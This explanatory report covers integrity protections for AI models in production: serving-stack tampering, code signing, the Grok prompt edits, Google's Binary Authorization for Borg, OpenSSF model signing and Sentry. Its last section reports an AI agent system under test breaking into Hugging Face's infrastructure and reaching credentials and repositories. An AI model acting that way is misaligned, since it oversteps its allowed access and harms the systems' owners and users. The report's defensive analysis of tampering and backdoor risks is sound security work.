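# Containers, virtual machines and code signing as protection against tampering with AI models in production

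## What a model-serving system is made of and who can change it

An AI model in production is a trained model that runs on a server and answers requests from people or other software. Training produces the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, which are stored in files that can reach hundreds of gigabytes. To use the weights, a server has to load them into the memory of a graphics processor (GPU), and other programs have to supply the input text and return the results. The serving stack is everything between a user's request and the model's answer: gateway, inference server, libraries, settings, weights, operating system and GPU. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) uses a broader definition that also includes document retrieval, memory stores, tools and the human operators.

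Each part of a model-serving system is a file, a program or a device that someone with the right access can change, and such a change can alter the model's answers. Operators defend against this mostly with tools that predate language models. Containers and virtual machines separate programs that share a machine, signatures let a server reject unapproved files, and some processors can prove to an outsider which software they started.

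### The path of one request

Suppose a customer asks a bank's assistant whether she can get a refund. Her question first reaches the gateway, the program that checks who is calling, limits how much each caller may send, counts usage for billing and picks a server. Whoever controls the routing can send the question to a different model. The customer would still get a fluent reply, though perhaps a slightly worse one. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes how a dishonest provider can run a degraded copy of the promised model (such as a quantized one, whose weights are rounded to save memory), substitute a cheaper model, or switch between models from request to request. The client sees only text and some standard metadata.

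*From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites a mid-2024 audit of nine commercial providers serving Meta's openly released Llama models. At 11 of the 31 endpoints tested, the distribution of answers differed from that of Meta's own weights. The audit does not establish intent, since a provider may have quantized a model to save money or misconfigured it.

Before the model runs, the bank's application joins the customer's question to the system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the customer normally never sees. The request also carries settings, such as the maximum length of an answer. Tampering with either requires no knowledge of machine learning. For example, deleting "do not" from the instruction "do not promise refunds" reverses it. *TensorCommitments* (2026) describes similar forgeries (a swapped name, a flipped negation, a quiet reversal of policy)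 and notes that they need not greatly change the scores the model gives to its most likely next words. The customer would read a confident promise of a refund, and the bank would probably first learn of the problem when she complained.

The inference server runs the prompt through the model's weights on the GPU, often in a batch with other customers' requests. It depends on many libraries and drivers. A patched library can alter the prompt, the weights in memory or the activations, which are the intermediate results of the calculation. It can also change only the finished answer. From outside, the reply still looks normal and arrives at the normal speed. *Inference-Layer Security* (2026) lists stolen credentials and leaks between customers as further dangers at this level.

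The weights are copied from storage to the server's disk, then into main memory, and then into GPU memory. Someone can change them at any of these locations, and a check at one does not cover the next. The time between checking a file and using it is called the check-to-use gap. A clumsy replacement would produce obvious gibberish, but a careful one could add a backdoor, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) describes as a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave while it performs normally otherwise. Model files can also contain code that runs when a server loads them. Zhou and colleagues cite a scan of Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, that found 91 malicious models with such code.

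How would the customer ever find out? Zhou and colleagues put her expectation into a formula. Let M* be the model in the contract and S whatever actually answers. Then service integrity requires, for every request x,

D(S(x), M*(x)) ≤ ε

Here S(x) and M*(x) are probability distributions over complete answers, D is an agreed measure of the distance between them, and ε allows for small numerical differences caused by hardware and batching. The bill must also match the tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) used, and loaded files must run no undeclared code. One answer is not enough to check the model, because a model that samples its words will answer the same question differently each time. A customer can instead compare a batch of answers with a batch from the reference weights. With an average of ten samples per prompt, such a test had a median power of 77.4% across a range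 of distortions, meaning that it detected the typical one about three times in four.

Customers can check a service running an open model by comparing its answers with those from the reference weights, which anyone can run. With a closed model, they can only compare the service's answers with its own past answers. A backdoor that responds to one secret phrase violates the requirement that answers match for every request, but a test that leaves out the phrase will miss it, so someone has to check the files and programs themselves.

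### Digests and signatures

A digest is a short fingerprint that a hash function computes from all the bits of a file. With SHA-256, a common hash function, the digest of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the digest of "Hello", which differs by one bit, begins 185f8db3. A signature is a value that the holder of a private key computes from a digest. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but producing it requires the private key.

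Small numbers show the difference. Let a model consist of three weights: 2, 7 and 1. For a toy digest, multiply each weight by its position, add the results, and keep the remainder after division by 33. That gives 2×1 + 7×2 + 1×3 = 19, and the publisher posts the file together with the number 19. If someone changes the 7 to a 5, the digest becomes 15, and a server that expects 19 rejects the file. But suppose the attacker can also edit the page where the 19 stands. He writes 15 there and the changed file passes. Anyone can compute a digest, so the number 15 carries no trace of who did. (Real hash functions also make it impractical to construct a different file with the same digest, which is easy with this toy.)

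The publisher signs using a toy version of the RSA scheme, with 3 and 33 as the public key and 7 as the private key. To sign 19, she raises it to the seventh power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 13, as the signature. The server checks the signature by raising 13 to the third power, which gives 2,197, and dividing by 33. The remainder is 19, which matches the file. The attacker can't reuse this signature because his altered file needs a number whose cube leaves a remainder of 15. That number is 27. He could compute it in one step with the private key, but without the key he has to search. Here he could try all 33 candidates, but real RSA keys are more than 600 digits long.

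The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) defines model signing as a way for recipients to verify that the expected source published a model and that nobody has tampered with it since. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), treats a signature as an integrity claim, in which a named party attests that a given model has a given digest.

Code signing depends on the signer, and anyone who steals the signer's private key can sign any file. In a rollback attack, an attacker replaces the current model with an older version that has a since-repaired flaw. The older version still passes the check because its signature is still valid. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that hashes and signatures only verify a file against its source. A model that was poisoned before the publisher signed it will therefore also pass.

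### Isolation and hardware records

Several programs usually share one physical server, called the host. The kernel is the core of the host's operating system and controls memory and devices. A container is a process that the kernel isolates from other processes and gives its own view of files and the network. All containers on a host share the same kernel, and each starts from an image, a packaged file system that holds the program and its libraries.

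A virtual machine (VM), also called a guest, is a simulated computer with its own kernel. Host software called the hypervisor creates it and controls its access to the real hardware. An attacker who takes over a guest's kernel must still get past the hypervisor to control the host, but containers share the host's kernel, so taking over that kernel gives the attacker every container on the host. Ordinary VMs and containers do not protect a program from the host itself.

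As software loads, the hardware records a digest of it, called a measurement. An attestation is a report of these measurements that the hardware signs and a remote party can check. The bank could demand an attestation from a rented server before handing over its weights.

Measurements describe software as it loads, but a server runs for weeks afterwards. *FlexServe* (2026), a design for protecting language models on phones, assumes that secure boot, which lets only approved software start, loads an intact kernel. It also assumes that the kernel may have bugs, and that an attacker who later exploits one can read or modify any memory page the kernel can reach. The device's start-up measurements would still be correct after such an attack, but they would not reveal it.

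### Who the attacker is

What a protection is worth depends on where the attacker stands. Six positions matter here.

| Position | Holds at the outset | Can change without exploiting any flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Employee with release rights | Permission to publish prompts, settings, code or weights | Anything those rights cover, through the normal release process |
| Holder of the storage | Write access to stored weight files or images | Files, before servers copy them |
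| Client on the network | A connection to the service | Only the content of his own requests |
| Tenant on the same machine | A container, a VM or a share of a GPU | Only his own workload |
| Administrator of the host | The host's operating system and hypervisor | Files, programs and ordinary memory on the machine |
| Person with physical access | The hardware | Chips, cables and memory modules |

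People can move from one row of the table to another by gaining more access. An outsider who steals a release engineer's password can log in with that engineer's rights. A client who finds a bug in the inference server may gain the server's rights. A tenant, meaning a customer or team whose workload shares the host or GPU with others, needs a flaw in the isolation or the hardware to reach another tenant's model. With a rented server, the administrator works for another company, which also controls physical access to the machine.

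Research covers these people unevenly. Of the 50 defences that Zhou and colleagues evaluate, 20 are designed to guard against the provider or an intermediary, but only 6 of the 70 attack and measurement studies in their sample examine that adversary. None of the defences is designed to guard against an attacker in the supply chain, probably because model signing has come more from industry groups than from academic papers.

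An attacker may want to change the model or only to read it. A model can have integrity, meaning nobody has changed it, without secrecy, meaning nobody has read it, and the reverse is also possible. Signing a weight file does not stop anyone who has a copy from reading it. Encryption hides a file's contents, but common forms of disk encryption do not detect changes to the encrypted data.

*The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) tests integrity and secrecy separately in software that runs models on personal computers. The integrity tests used deliberately malformed model files across four model families and a 24-hour run of automated fuzzing, which bombards a program with mutated inputs. No malformed file loaded and nothing crashed. This result doesn't rule out tampering, because a loader that rejects malformed files will still accept a well-formed file with the wrong weights. The study then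 examined failures of secrecy, beginning with how long the text of a prompt stays readable in memory.

### Official guidance

*Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners, is for organisations that run AI systems built elsewhere. According to SecurityWeek's summary, the guidance recommends validating the system before and during use, securing exposed interfaces, monitoring the model's behaviour and protecting the weights. Several documents have followed, including CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), which announced joint advice on securing the data that organisations use to train and operate models.

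The guidance most relevant to tampering comes from the Australian Cyber Security Centre, which published it in October 2025 and updated it in March 2026. Agencies from seven other countries co-signed it. It recommends hashes or signatures for models and software, a registry of approved model versions, signed drivers and firmware, and verified boot.

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, requires developers to release hashes of the model components they pass to others, so that recipients can verify their "authenticity". As the toy example shows, a hash alone does that only if it reaches the recipient by a route the attacker cannot write to. The standard also requires developers to keep an audit trail that covers models and prompts, but it only recommends logging each change to a system prompt. This is lenient, because anyone with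 a text editor can subvert that part of the stack.

In the United States, detailed guidance is unfinished. The *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), a preliminary draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), proposes that operators track and version configuration values as strictly as software and keep protected backups of validated models. NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* page, which uses the project's new name, still lists the draft as under review after the comment period.

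NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlay for Securing AI Systems* (2026) contains proposed controls on software integrity, provenance and who may make changes. In it, NIST warns that minor configuration changes could significantly alter a model's behaviour. The document is an annotated outline that covers predictive models and leaves generative ones to a later volume. NIST planned in the outline to publish a full draft by the end of June 2026 and the finished series in 2027, if resources allowed. On 20 October the project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still offered only the outline. A newer joint document, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), concerns AI agents that exceed their instructions, which is a different problem from tampering.

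Nearly all of this advice is for the organisations that build or run the model. Zhou and colleagues compared seven groups of standards and regulations, not including ETSI's, and found none that requires providers to let customers verify which model processed a request.

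## How an employee changed the live prompt of xAI's Grok

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs a chatbot called Grok, which also replies to users in public on the social network X. In February and again in May 2025, Grok started giving strange answers because somebody had edited its system prompt. xAI said that nobody had approved either edit. The two cases show what a person with release rights can do to a model without touching its weights.

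### The edits of February and May 2025

Users on X, who could see xAI's prompts, noticed the February edit within days of the launch of Grok 3. It added an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Nolan (2025) reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee* that Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, blamed an employee who had pushed the change without asking anyone for confirmation. The employee had thought it would help, and xAI reverted it once people complained.

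Babuschkin thought the system had worked as it should. The open prompt did expose the edit, but it was outsiders who caught it, and only after release. According to eWeek, he also said that code reviewers had missed the change, which is hard to reconcile with an employee making it without asking anyone.

The second edit was much more visible. According to xAI, someone made an "unauthorized modification" at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directing the Grok bot on X to give a specific response on a political topic. Users who asked about a wrestling match or the changing name of HBO's streaming service got replies about "white genocide" in South Africa. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* describes several of these exchanges, and CNBC reproduced the behaviour. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*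 reports that the replies stopped within a few hours and that many were deleted. xAI did not answer reporters' questions for more than a day.

xAI later admitted that someone had circumvented its "existing code review process for prompt changes" (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches*, 2025). So xAI required review, but a prompt could be published without it. The company did not explain how or name the person. It promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub, to add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review, and to set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock.

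### What became of the promises

xAI did publish the prompts, and SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, an entry in a software directory, still listed the collection in May 2026. But a published prompt is only useful as a check if it matches the one in use, and within two months there was reason to doubt that.

In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI traced this to a software update on 7 July that had reintroduced deprecated instructions. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot, according to the company's statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). This was a poor result given that xAI had promised round-the-clock monitoring. The programmer Simon Willison then noticed that a sentence xAI blamed for the behaviour was missing from the history of its published prompts. He called xAI's manual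 publishing process inadequate and suggested that the public copy should update automatically with each release.

Outsiders have no good way to check the promise about review. In its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), xAI counts system prompts among its safeguards because they contain the instructions that enforce its basic refusal policy. The framework's security section covers encryption of weights, role-based access and monitoring, and lists insiders as a threat, but it has no rule about who must approve a new prompt. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the safety frameworks of xAI and four other companies sometimes lack independent audits and clear decision authority.

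The July case is the later incident most like the first two, but xAI described it as a faulty update, not an unauthorised one. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) also mentions the 2016 scandal over Microsoft's chatbot Tay, but in that case users baited the bot from outside. Users found Grok's February edit by reading the public prompt and the May edit because the answers were absurd. Other companies may have had unapproved edits that nobody noticed, since users can't read a secret prompt and a subtle edit wouldn't produce absurd answers.

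### Why isolation and file signing would not have helped

Even a perfectly secure virtual machine would not have stopped the employee from changing Grok's prompt. Containers and virtual machines protect a program from other programs on the same machine, but the employee made this change through the channel that xAI itself used to update Grok. The inference server would have applied the edited prompt, as designed. A signature on the weight files would also have stayed valid, since no weight had changed.

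xAI could have signed the prompt too. But if a release system signs whatever an authorised employee publishes, then the edited prompt gets a valid signature like any other. The remedy for this attacker is to make sure that no employee can publish alone.

### Google's Binary Authorization for Borg

Google built Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB) for this purpose. Borg starts Google's programs, called jobs, on clusters of up to tens of thousands of machines, and BAB controls which jobs may start. Google (2019) credited BAB with reducing insider risk, which includes the risk of an outsider using an employee's stolen credentials. Google Cloud's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, last updated in May 2024, stresses that the check applies whether or not the person means harm. This matters for Grok because the February employee apparently meant well.

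If the bank ran its refund assistant under BAB, an engineer who wanted to change the program would first submit the new source code to a central repository. At least one other engineer and the system's owners would then have to approve it.

A build service then turns the approved source into a runnable program. It works in a locked-down environment, separate from the employees who request the builds, and issues a signed certificate called provenance. The certificate lists the sources and other components used, the build settings, and the digests of the output files. If the engineer later swaps in a different program, its digest won't match the one in the certificate, and a program she builds on her own laptop won't have valid provenance.

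The program goes into a container image, and the engineer requests that Borg start it under the assistant's service identity, a kind of account for software. Only the staff who run the service may make this request. Even then, Borg's central controller first checks with BAB that the job satisfies a policy written by the service's owners. By default, the policy requires that Google can trace the image to human-readable source in the repository, and that any settings supplied at launch have gone through the same review as code. Checking a workload before a cluster lets it start is called admission control.

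A job that passes receives a cryptographic certificate, which it must present when it requests data from other services. A job that fails doesn't start, so it can't access the customer records. The engineer also can't loosen the policy without anyone noticing, because changing the policy requires a code change that must be reviewed.

BAB also rechecks running jobs at least once a day, for example because a policy has changed, but then it only notifies their owners of violations. Google's product for outside customers, described in Google Cloud's *Binary Authorization*, has an audit-only mode called a dry run. It logs the deployments that a new policy would have blocked but lets them go ahead, so a company can find out which legitimate releases the policy would break. In this mode, the product would have logged the Grok edits without blocking them.

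In an emergency, a developer can set a flag that skips the check, but has to supply a justification. BAB logs the event with a snapshot of the code and alerts both the central security team and the team that owns the service. The customer version has a similar "breakglass" flag. Google Cloud's *Deploy only what you trust* justifies it by noting that urgent fixes don't always follow the normal release process.

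Google has since carried key ideas from BAB into Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), an open specification that grades how well an organisation protects its software before release. It has separate levels for handling source code and building programs. The source levels come from SLSA's *Source* and the build levels from its version 1.0 overview.

| Level | Source code | Build |
|---|---|---|
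| 1 | The organisation keeps it under version control | A record shows how the build ran |
| 2 | The system preserves the history and records who changed what | A hosted build service signs the record |
| 3 | The system enforces the organisation's own rules on changes | The build service is hardened against tampering |
| 4 | Two trusted people must agree to every change | (no such level) |

A company could reach the top build level and still be vulnerable to edits like those made to Grok's prompt. Its build service would correctly certify that the program came from the company's source, even if one employee had added a sentence to that source an hour earlier. Only the fourth source level is meant to stop a single employee from making such a change.

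### What the check would have done to the Grok edits

Whether Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB) would have stopped the May edit depends on where Grok's prompt was stored, which xAI hasn't disclosed. If the prompt was a file in the repository and reached the server as part of the program or its settings, BAB would have blocked the edit. Whoever made it had bypassed code review, and BAB checks for evidence of that review at launch. The emergency flag would still have been available at 3:15 a.m., but using it would have alerted two teams immediately.

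It is less clear whether BAB would have blocked the February edit. If the employee consulted nobody, it would have. If reviewers saw the change and let it pass, as the remark about code reviewers suggests, the edit had its second approval and BAB would have accepted it. BAB would probably have accepted the July update too, since nothing in xAI's account suggests that anyone evaded review. A reviewer of that update may have seen a few changed lines of code and no sign that they would revive old instructions. SLSA requires that reviewers get a clear view of the result of accepting a change. For a chatbot, that should include the complete prompt as the model will receive it.

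If the server fetched its prompt from a database while running, staff could change the wording without restarting anything, but BAB would not check the prompt. An edit would not change the program or start a new job, and the daily recheck would find nothing wrong, so all three edits would have gone live. The operator could close this gap by allowing only one reviewed program to write to the database, and having that program copy prompts from the repository.

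Google's practice shows why companies might resist reviewing every prompt change. Google exempts some iterative machine-learning work from human review before deployment and uses other controls instead, because reviewing each change by hand doesn't suit such work. Adjusting a prompt is similar, because an engineer changes a phrase, looks at the answers and tries again. A sensible compromise would be to let engineers change test prompts without approval and require it only for the prompt that the public gets.

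### What AI laboratories have published about two-person approval

*Frontier Model Security*, a July 2023 post by Anthropic, made the broadest early proposal, calling for two-party control over all systems used to develop, train, host and deploy frontier models. Nobody would have standing access to critical production systems. An employee would have to ask a colleague for temporary access and give a business reason. Anthropic said at the time that it was implementing such controls.

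The details Anthropic later published mostly concern theft. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that an employee who needs access to model weights must use a physical security key, give a justification and get time-limited authorisation from a second person. Anthropic also requires signed changes, and in some cases additional reviews, for repositories that contain weights and security infrastructure. These rules would also hinder tampering. But the standard does not cover "sophisticated insiders", who are the employees best placed to change a model. Anthropic defines them as people who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights.

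OpenAI's published controls have a similar emphasis. In 2024, OpenAI described multi-party approval for changes to its research infrastructure and for access to unreleased weights, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, lists multi-party approval among the protections for unreleased weights. For insiders, it lists screening, training and monitoring for unusual activity.

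Tampering has become more prominent in Anthropic's recent plans. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that, once AI can automate the work of large research teams, developers guard against unauthorised modification of models by any insider, including the chief executive. The recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow it if other developers do not. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets a goal of keeping central records of all critical development work by January 2027 and using AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by human and AI insiders.

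AI coding assistants also complicate two-party review. Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into Anthropic's production codebases, according to the company's August 2026 risk report, which Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) summarises. If an engineer asks Claude for a change and approves it herself, only one human has agreed to it. This would not count as two-party review under SLSA, which defines a trusted person as a human. The specification lets organisations exempt trusted robots, but only if no single person can influence their identity or code. A coding assistant that takes instructions from one engineer hardly qualifies.

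### Delay and collusion

Requiring a second approval slows down urgent fixes. An engineer who saw Grok's replies at 4 a.m. on 14 May might have wanted to remove the offending text while her colleagues were asleep. An emergency flag would let her act alone, but it would also let a malicious colleague do so, leaving only an alarm and a log entry as protection against him. A better arrangement is to let any engineer restore the last reviewed prompt without new approval. This exception should cover only recent versions, since it would otherwise allow a rollback attack.

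Review is also fallible. An older SLSA document mentions a case in which two-person review caught most, but not all, deliberately planted vulnerabilities. If a reviewer catches nine out of ten harmful edits, an insider who submits ten, each disguised as an honest mistake, has about a 65% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65), though someone may notice the pattern.

Two employees can defeat the scheme by colluding. If one writes the edit and the other approves it, the edit passes BAB's checks. An attacker who has stolen both employees' passwords can do the same, and so can a manager whose subordinates don't feel free to refuse. Requiring a third person's approval would make collusion harder, but it would further delay every honest change. After a collusion, there is still a record of who approved what, and Google keeps the source code behind it for at least 18 months.

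## Signing model files with the OpenSSF format

Someone who can write to a company's model storage can change a model without going through the release process. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) cites an intern at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, who sabotaged the company's internal models. Mihai Maruseac, who leads OpenSSF's AI working group, describes what is probably the same case in OpenSSF's *Signing the Future* (2026). An intern tampered with a checkpoint, a saved copy of a half-trained model, and a colleague's training job restarted from it and produced a less accurate model. If the job had checked a signature first, it would have rejected the checkpoint, unless the intern could have signed it himself.

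Models that pass between companies are also exposed to tampering. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) point out in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* that the team that trains a large model is usually not the team that deploys it. Public hubs such as Hugging Face and Kaggle gave users no sign that an uploaded model matched the one that left training. Several accounts on Hugging Face offer Llama models, but only one is Meta's. According to Maruseac, the others belong to security researchers who want to show that a familiar name doesn't prove a model is authentic.

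OpenSSF released version 1.0 of a signing library in April 2025, after a year of work with Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. In June the group published the file format separately, as OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), so that programmers could write compatible tools in languages other than Python.

### From a directory of files to one signature

OMS signs a list of the files in a model's directory, which avoids two problems described in Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025). If the publisher signs each file separately, an attacker can combine new weights with old settings, and every file will still pass verification. Signing the whole directory as a single block means that the publisher must process hundreds of gigabytes again after a small correction to one settings file.

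The signing program first computes a digest of every file, and it can split a very large file into pieces and hash them separately. It lists the file names and digests in a manifest and puts the manifest into an in-toto statement, a standard format for machine-readable claims about software. Then it signs the statement and places the statement and signature in an envelope. Finally, it adds whatever a recipient needs to check the signature, such as a certificate, and saves everything next to the model as one small file called a Sigstore bundle. The method works for any model format because it does not change the model's own files.

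Suppose the bank's refund assistant consists of three files: weights, settings and a tokenizer, which translates between pieces of text and the numbers the model uses. With the toy digest from the first section, the weights 2, 7 and 1 again give 2×1 + 7×2 + 1×3 = 19. After the publisher signs, someone with access to the bank's storage swaps two entries in the tokenizer.

| File | Contents when signed | Digest in the manifest | Contents on the server | Digest on the server |
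|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 2, 7, 1 | 19 | 2, 7, 1 | 19 |
| Settings | 4, 3 | 10 | 4, 3 | 10 |
| Tokenizer | 1, 2, 1 | 8 | 2, 1, 1 | 7 |

The swap could mean that the customer reads "approved" wherever the model chose "refused", although no weight has changed.

To sign the manifest, the publisher applies the same rule to the three digests. She calculates 19×1 + 10×2 + 8×3 = 63 and divides by 33, which leaves a remainder of 30. She then uses her private key, 7, to turn 30 into the signature 24. The server cubes 24 to get 13,824 and divides by 33. The remainder is again 30, so the manifest is hers. Then the server hashes the files on its own disk and gets 19, 10 and 7. The last number should be 8, so it rejects the model. If the attacker also changes the 8 in the manifest to a 7, the manifest's digest becomes 27 and no longer matches the signature.

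Red Hat tested this by signing a copy of IBM's Granite 3.2 model, deleting the settings file and running the check again. The check failed with the message "Signature mismatch". An extra file would also cause a failure, unless it was excluded from the check. The library lets people exclude files, and the example in its documentation, Sigstore's *model_signing*, excludes the README. An attacker can change an excluded file without causing the check to fail, so only files that the server never reads should be excluded.

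### What a thief gains from each kind of key

OMS accepts several kinds of key, which carry different risks. The simplest is a bare key pair, as in the toy example. A thief who copies the private key can sign models in the publisher's name until every recipient has stopped trusting the public key, and the publisher has to contact all the recipients itself. Version 1.1 of the library, released in October 2025, added support for hardware such as USB security keys. These devices are built never to release the private key, so the thief has to steal the device or take over a computer while the device is plugged into it.

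A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a named party. Recipients who trust the issuer don't have to collect a key from every publisher. Someone who steals a publisher's private key can still sign as that publisher until the certificate expires or the issuer revokes it, and revocation only works if recipients check for it. Stealing the issuer's key is worse, because the thief could then make certificates in any publisher's name. OMS also accepts self-signed certificates, which publishers issue to themselves, but these are little better than a bare key.

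OpenSSF instead recommends signing through Sigstore, a public signing service. The signer logs in with an ordinary account, such as a GitHub account, or a training job presents its own identity. Sigstore then issues a certificate that ties a new key to that identity and stays valid just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into a public log. The bundle contains proof of the log entry, so a recipient can still verify the model years after the certificate expires.

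This leaves no long-lived key to steal. A thief who finds last month's key on a disk can't use it, because its certificate has expired. But if he takes over a release engineer's account or the training job, he can request a new certificate and sign a bad model as the company. An insider can also pass off his own model as the company's. This leaves a public record in the log, but the company will only notice if someone watches the log for its name, so Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* overstates the protection when it presents the log as a way to stop insiders from doing this.

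With Sigstore, the recipient also has to specify which identity he expects the signer to have. The library rightly has no default, because one of the Llama imitators could sign a model under his own account and the signature would be valid. The recipient therefore has to learn the right identity from somewhere other than the download page.

### Who signs and who checks

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in NGC, its download catalogue, since March 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. A "Signed" badge marks these models, but relying on the badge means trusting the catalogue that displays it. NIM, NVIDIA's ready-made container for running models, automatically compares downloaded files with known checksums but doesn't check the signature. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* describes how to check it manually. The customer identifies the model version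 the container uses, downloads the model and its signature, fetches NVIDIA's certificate and runs the OpenSSF tool.

The certificate also comes from NGC, so an attacker who controlled the catalogue could replace the model, signature and certificate together, and the check would still succeed for a first-time customer. A customer who had kept an earlier copy of the certificate would notice the change.

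IBM offers a better way to check certificates. For Granite 5.0 and later models, IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* tells users to get the root certificate from its issuer, DigiCert, and to compare the certificates' fingerprints with those on IBM's website. An intruder who swapped the certificates at a model hub would have to alter IBM's site too. IBM signed Granite 4.2 and earlier models through Sigstore, which OpenSSF recommends. It gives no reason for the change, and it still calls model signing experimental.

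Google's Kaggle worked with OpenSSF to make signing effortless. OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) describes a prototype in which the author uploads a model as usual and Kaggle signs it through Sigstore under the author's Kaggle identity. Maruseac said in July 2026 that Kaggle's upload tool calls the signing library and that its servers verify the result. A model that someone altered between training and upload still gets a valid signature, and because Kaggle itself vouches for the login, whoever controls Kaggle could sign as any of its users.

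In its September 2025 guidance on model signing, CoSAI accepts signing as late as upload but prefers signing as soon as training ends, because an insider could change the model in between. It recommends that recipients verify a model right after download and ideally again just before the server loads it from disk, which shortens the time between check and use. Recipients should decide beforehand whose signatures to accept. Their policy can also ban risky file types such as pickle, a Python format that can run code when a program opens it.

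Anyone who fine-tunes or quantizes a model changes its files and so has to sign the new version. CoSAI describes three levels of maturity for model signing. An organisation first signs its model files, then links each model's signature to those of the models it came from, and eventually adds signed statements about training and testing, which software can check against a policy. The signatures from NVIDIA and IBM mostly belong to the first level.

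The tools for the higher levels aren't finished yet. OMS currently allows one statement per file, so a model with a long history would need dozens of signature files. Version 2 of the format is supposed to combine them. An early proposal gave each signature its own line in a shared file, but Maruseac noted that somebody could delete a line, perhaps the one that records a bad test result. He also hoped that frameworks such as PyTorch would one day verify every model before loading it, which would protect users who never run the check themselves, but this was still only a plan in July 2026.

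### Sentry and the cost of checking

Frequent checks take time because each one hashes the model. Gan and Ghodsi found that a processor needed up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, an old language model of about 8.6 gigabytes. At that rate, a 400-gigabyte model would take about 20 minutes, and an operator who restarts servers often might be tempted to skip the check. Some systems also copy weights directly from storage into GPU memory, so the main processor never receives them and can't hash them.

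Gan and Ghodsi's system, Sentry, hashes the weights on the GPU after they arrive. Common hash functions read a file from beginning to end, and each step needs the result of the one before, so they make poor use of a GPU's ability to work in parallel. Sentry instead splits the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes and computes the blocks' digests in parallel. It then hashes the digests in pairs and repeats this with the results until only one digest is left, a structure called a Merkle tree. If a weight changes, its block's digest changes, and so does every digest computed from it, including the final one.

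The layers of a model are usually scattered across GPU memory. Gan and Ghodsi first tried copying them into one continuous stretch, but that doubled the memory the model needed. Their best design leaves the layers in place and uses a lookup table to find each block. This took 54 megabytes of extra memory for GPT2-XL. On an NVIDIA RTX A6000, the in-place design was 11 to 269 times as fast as hashing on the CPU, and signing the result added about 9 milliseconds.

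The higher figure comes from the SHA-3 hash function. With the more common SHA-256, for which modern processors have special instructions, the gain ranged from 1.1 to 30 times across all of Sentry's designs. The comparison also somewhat overstates the GPU's advantage, because the baseline hashed the model as a single stream. The OpenSSF library can split the work into pieces, so a 64-core processor like the one in the test could probably have done better. The largest model tested was GPT2-XL, and Sentry only runs on NVIDIA hardware.

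Sentry catches changes made on disk or on the way to the GPU, including those made after an earlier check of the files. But it hashes only the model's layers, so it would miss the swapped tokenizer in the bank's example. It also can't use an ordinary OMS signature, because that covers files and Sentry needs a digest of the weights as they are laid out in memory. The bank would want both checks, and its supplier would have to publish a signature for each.

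### What signatures would have shown after the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 an AI agent system broke into part of Hugging Face's production infrastructure. The intruder was a model that OpenAI was testing, according to CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack* (2026). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, states that the company had found "no evidence" that anyone had altered public models, datasets or hosted apps, and that it had verified that its container images and published packages were clean.

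The statement about images and packages is stronger because it reports that they passed a check. The statement about models reports only that a search found nothing, so its value depends on how thorough the search was. The disclosure doesn't describe either method. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* recounts that Hugging Face later reported that the agents had accessed an internal database, production clusters, service credentials and a small set of source-code repositories. This doesn't contradict the statement about models, but the evidence for that statement was in Hugging Face's own records, and users had to trust the company's account.

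After the breach at Hugging Face, outsiders could check a few models without access to the company's logs. IBM had signed all the Granite 4.0 checkpoints it put on Hugging Face, so anyone could download one and verify its signature against IBM's identity to find out whether the files still matched the ones IBM had signed. For an unsigned model, the best an outsider can do is compare it with a copy from before the breach, if somebody kept one. A digest on the model's own page is weak evidence, because the intruder might have changed that too.

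Even so, an intruder could have gotten around the signatures. He could alter the model and delete its signature file, and a user who didn't know that IBM signs its models would suspect nothing. He could also mount a rollback attack by substituting an older signed version. Nor could anyone tell from a signature whether he had read a private model.

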